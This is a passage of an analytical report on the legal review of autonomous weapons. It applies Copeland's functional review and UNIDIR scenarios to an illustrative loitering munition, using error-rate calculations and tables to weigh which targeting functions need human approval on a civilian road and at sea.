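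### Copeland's functional review

Copeland sets out the method in the *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) of the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. He says a traditional review has four steps. Lawyers first decide whether the item is a weapon that needs review, and then whether any treaty specifically bans or restricts it. Third, they check it against general prohibitions, such as those on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects. Fourth, they may add limits from national policy.

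This review normally leaves out distinction, proportionality and precautions, because those rules govern how people use a weapon on a particular occasion. That makes sense for a rifle, but it leaves a gap when the weapon does some of the targeting itself. Copeland would therefore add a functional review, which examines how well the software performs each function that the targeting rules govern.

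The functional review can have eight elements. Suppose lawyers are reviewing a loitering munition that hunts mobile air-defence vehicles, and have reached the function of matching a vehicle to the target profile. They would:

1. Identify the legal rules that govern the function, which here are distinction and the duty to verify targets.
2. Identify the standard of compliance, such as reasonable certainty that a matched vehicle is an air-defence vehicle.
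3. Identify the setting, such as an empty desert or a busy road.
4. Obtain technical and performance data, including how often the software misses a target and how often it accepts a bus.
5. Analyse the legal risk in each setting.
6. Determine how much human control the weapon needs to be lawful.
7. Confirm which people are responsible.
8. Identify problems of reliability, predictability and explainability. For example, testers may find that the software accepts crane lorries in the rain and be unable to explain why.

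Copeland wants reviewers to test each function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They may find that the weapon can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. He also suggests that states begin the review when they design a weapon and continue it while the weapon is in service, which would let lawyers review it again after a software update.

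Under the sixth element, human control is a means of complying with the law, so reviewers may require less of it as the software improves. A state can also add its own policy on ethics and human control at this stage, and that policy could permanently reserve a function for people.

In March 2024 Copeland wrote that the Australian Defence Force had added the functional step to its guide for weapon reviews and would trial it over the next 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but the force does not appear to have published the results. In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. According to Cyber Daily, the armed forces said that they would review all weapons, including those that use AI, and that they must document each transfer of accountability as a system moves from acquisition into service.

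Published results would help other governments. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) saw limited state practice and the lack of standard methods as obstacles to effective reviews. Australia has since convened expert meetings on the subject, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third.

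### Air-defence vehicles on a civilian road

Reviewers can now take realistic scenarios from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) describe military operations in two fictional wars, after consulting experts who included Copeland. Users can set variables in each scenario, such as the reliability of intelligence and the number of civilians nearby, to favourable, adverse or uncertain. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) counts 43 scenarios and stresses that the compendium asks legal questions without answering them. One is how far the law requires a human operator to assess proportionality, "if at all".

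Three of the scenarios supply details for an invented mission. In the first, a mobile missile system hides in a city, transmits only briefly and moves often. In the second, civilians keep using a country road despite warnings because they have to farm and get to market, and their vehicles bunch up at narrow points. In the third, small commercial vehicles share a mountain road with a military convoy, which will soon reach a stretch where steep slopes block the view from above.

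Suppose that 20 crewed air-defence vehicles are moving between hiding places in a valley. Over two hours they share the road with 1,980 other vehicles, mostly lorries, buses and vans. A commander has enough loitering munitions to strike everything that matches the target profile. The enemy radars transmit too briefly to be a reliable guide, so the munitions depend mainly on their cameras. The figures for this mission, and for the version at sea below, are illustrative.

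### Counting the false matches

The software detects 95 per cent of the air-defence vehicles and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others. There are 20 targets and 1,980 other vehicles, or 99 for every target. The munitions therefore correctly match 20 × 0.95 = 19 targets and wrongly match 1,980 × 0.01 ≈ 20 other vehicles. Slightly less than half of the matches are targets. A strike based on those odds alone would not meet even Norway's standard of "more likely than not".

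Suppose an operator examines every match on video and rejects 80 per cent of the false matches and 5 per cent of the correct ones. That leaves about 18 targets and 4 other vehicles.

In general, let *T* be the number of targets, *N* the number of other objects, *d* the share of targets that the software detects and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly accepts. The share of matches that are targets is

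(*d* × *T*) / (*d* × *T* + *f* × *N*)

The result depends heavily on *N*, which is much smaller on the open sea. In the favourable version of one UNIDIR naval scenario, missile boats approach a convoy in open water with little civilian traffic. Suppose there are 20 missile boats to target and only 20 other vessels in the area, and the error rates are the same as on the road. The software then makes 19 correct matches and 0.2 false ones, or one false match in every five missions.

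| Setting | Who decides | Targets struck | Others struck | Share of strikes on targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Software alone | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Road | Software, then a person | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Road, stricter threshold | Software alone | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Road, stricter threshold | Software, then a person | 13 | 0.4 | 97% |
| Open sea | Software alone | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Open sea | Software, then a person | 18 | 0.04 | 99.8% |

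The stricter threshold detects only 70 per cent of the targets but wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of other vehicles. The figures for combining it with a person's check are probably too favourable, because the remaining false matches are those that look most like air-defence vehicles, and that person may catch fewer than 80 per cent of them.

The commander must choose the right measure when applying the earlier test of whether a person or a machine meets a minimum standard. The software's error rates are the same on the road and at sea, so a standard based on error rates alone would give the same result in both places. But if the standard is that at least 80 per cent of strikes hit a target, approval is a human-only function on the road and a human-or-machine function at sea.

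A commander may reasonably think that 4 civilian vehicles are far too many and raise the minimum to 95 per cent. On the road, the software then falls short at the original threshold, with or without a person. At the stricter threshold, it meets the minimum only with a person. At sea, it still meets the minimum with or without one.

The commander can also change when or where the weapon is used. At the original threshold, the software would meet the 80 per cent minimum by itself if no more than 475 other vehicles used the road during the mission. She might keep traffic within that limit by waiting until night or searching a shorter stretch.

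Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that engineers can also use the scenarios to work backwards from the intended use to the technical requirements. For 95 per cent of strikes on the busy road to hit targets without a person's help, the software could wrongly accept only about 0.05 per cent of other vehicles, a twentieth of its present rate. To be 95 per cent confident that it had reached that level, testers would need to run it on about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a false match.

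The operator's performance can vary, as the software's can. With 39 matches in two hours, she has an average of about three minutes for each, but many may arrive together at a narrow point in the road. If she then catches only 40 per cent of the false matches, she approves strikes on about 12 vehicles that are not targets, and the share of strikes on targets falls to 60 per cent. This is below the 80 per cent minimum even with a person approving strikes, so the commander must slow the mission down or add operators.

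Counting strikes can also understate the danger at sea, because one of the other vessels may be a ferry carrying 300 people. UNIDIR's naval scenarios include fishing boats that radar may confuse with missile boats, and waves that degrade the radar picture. Either could raise the rate of false matches well above 1 per cent.

### The verdicts on nine functions

The table below gives each test's verdict on the munition's functions. "Either" means a person or the software may perform the function. "No result" means people have not agreed on the answers needed to score performance. The performance verdicts assume the original threshold and an 80 per cent minimum.

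| Function | Performance | Law | Morality | Lock or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the category | No result | Person | Person | Lock: the munition cannot add categories |
| Writing the target profile | Either | Either, if a person accepts the result | Either, if a person answers for it | Choice of who writes it; lock it before launch |
| Setting the confidence threshold | No result | Person | Person | Lock: the munition cannot lower it |
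| Searching | Either | Either | Either | Choice, within locked limits on area and time |
| Matching | Either, as a first sift | Either | Either | Choice |
| Weighing civilian harm | No result | Person, for now | Person, if people may die | Lock on the road; advance limits at sea |
| Approving the strike | Person on the road; either at sea | Person on the road; at sea, person if feasible | Person, if the dignity argument holds | Lock on the road; disputed at sea |
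| Guiding | Either | Either | Either | Choice |
| Aborting | Best with both | Whoever can feasibly do it | Person must have the chance | Lock: either can abort, and neither can overrule the other |

Under all the tests, a designer can choose whether a person or software does the searching, matching and guiding, as long as the munition cannot extend its own search area or flight time. A person who watched all 2,000 vehicles would have 3.6 seconds for each, so it makes sense to let the software do the first sift.

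Humans must choose the target category and set the threshold because people must decide what to attack and how many mistakes to risk. The person who sets the threshold may protect more civilians than the operator who approves the strikes. The stricter setting cuts the number of other vehicles struck from 20 to 2, while the operator cuts it to 4. The stricter setting also misses more targets, so a commander who wants both protection and effectiveness has to decide how to combine the two.

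The target profile is different because software can learn from thousands of pictures what an air-defence vehicle looks like, and may describe it better than a person could. The person's task is to test the profile and decide whether it is good enough. The designer should then lock the profile before launch so that the munition cannot change it by learning in flight.

Weighing civilian harm is separate from spotting false matches, because even one of the 18 correct strikes on the road could hit a launcher stuck in traffic beside a full bus. Vessels at sea are farther apart, so a commander can do more of the weighing before launch, for example by forbidding any strike within a kilometre of another vessel.

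Aborting works best if both the operator and the munition can do it. The operator may hear from troops nearby that a bus has broken down beside the target. The munition's camera may pick up people on the road in the last seconds, after the video link has failed. One question in UNIDIR's scenarios is whether a weapon can recognise that soldiers are surrendering and break off the attack. If it cannot, the soldiers' only protection is the operator, who cannot abort once the link has failed.

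### Where the tests disagree

On the road, all three tests support having a person approve each strike, although the moral test does so only for those who accept the dignity argument. The designer should therefore lock this function, so that the munition cannot dive until the operator sends a coded message approving a strike on that particular vehicle.

The lock prevents some strikes on targets when the operator loses contact. Suppose hills block the link in a third of the valley and the vehicles are spread evenly along the road. The locked munitions would strike about 12 targets instead of 18, and about 3 civilian vehicles instead of 4. If the commander could let them attack alone in the blocked third, they would strike about 6 more targets and 7 more civilian vehicles. A supporter of operational choice would have to defend that exchange, which is a bad one unless the targets are about to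 do something much worse.

The disagreement is sharper at sea. Under the performance test, either a person or the software may approve strikes, but the duty to take feasible precautions can require more. If the link works, a person should probably check each match. But she will also mistakenly reject some real targets. On the road, she prevents about 17 wrong strikes for every target she mistakenly rejects, while at sea she mistakenly rejects about 6 missile boats for every wrong strike she prevents. If each of those boats can sink a ship in the convoy, a commander could argue that the check is not feasible, especially if it also takes time.

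The dignity argument takes no account of this calculation. There are people on the missile boats just as there are in the air-defence vehicles, so someone must consider whether to kill them. A constitutive argument, on which a program's output is never an approval, also gives the same answer in both places. Changing one fact at a time shows what each argument depends on:

| Change | Performance test | Dignity argument | Constitutive argument |
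|---|---|---|---|
| The mission moves from the road to the open sea | Changes from person to either | Still requires a person | Still requires a person |
| On the road, the software makes a twentieth as many false matches | Changes from person to either | Still requires a person | Still requires a person |
| At sea, the missile boats have no crew | Still allows either | No longer requires a person | Still requires a person |

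The constitutive argument establishes less than it appears to in the table, although it looks the firmest of the three. It shows that nobody has approved the strike on a particular boat. That makes the strike wrong only if every strike needs its own approval, and the law of war contains no such general rule. Someone who relies on the dignity argument can claim that attacks on people do need individual approval, but must then accept that the operator will sometimes let a dangerous missile boat escape.

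The commander may be able to reduce the disagreement in the case at sea. If aircraft have been watching the 20 boats since they left port, she can examine the formation and approve an attack on it before launch. This satisfies the weaker version of the dignity argument because her one decision covers a known group, as long as the munitions attack only those boats and break off if they lose track of them. She cannot do this in the valley, where the vehicles hide and reappear among civilian traffic.

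If the commander has not seen the boats beforehand, a government has to choose between the tests. Under the performance test, it could build a sea version that lets the commander decide whether a person must approve each strike. If it accepts the dignity argument, it should make that approval mandatory at sea as well.

A single munition whose software requires approval over land and makes it optional over water would be cheaper than two versions. But an enemy who jams or falsifies satellite navigation signals could make it behave over the valley as if it were at sea. A later commander could also turn on the automatic mode near the road by changing a boundary on a map. Building separate versions, with a physical lock in the land version, avoids both problems.
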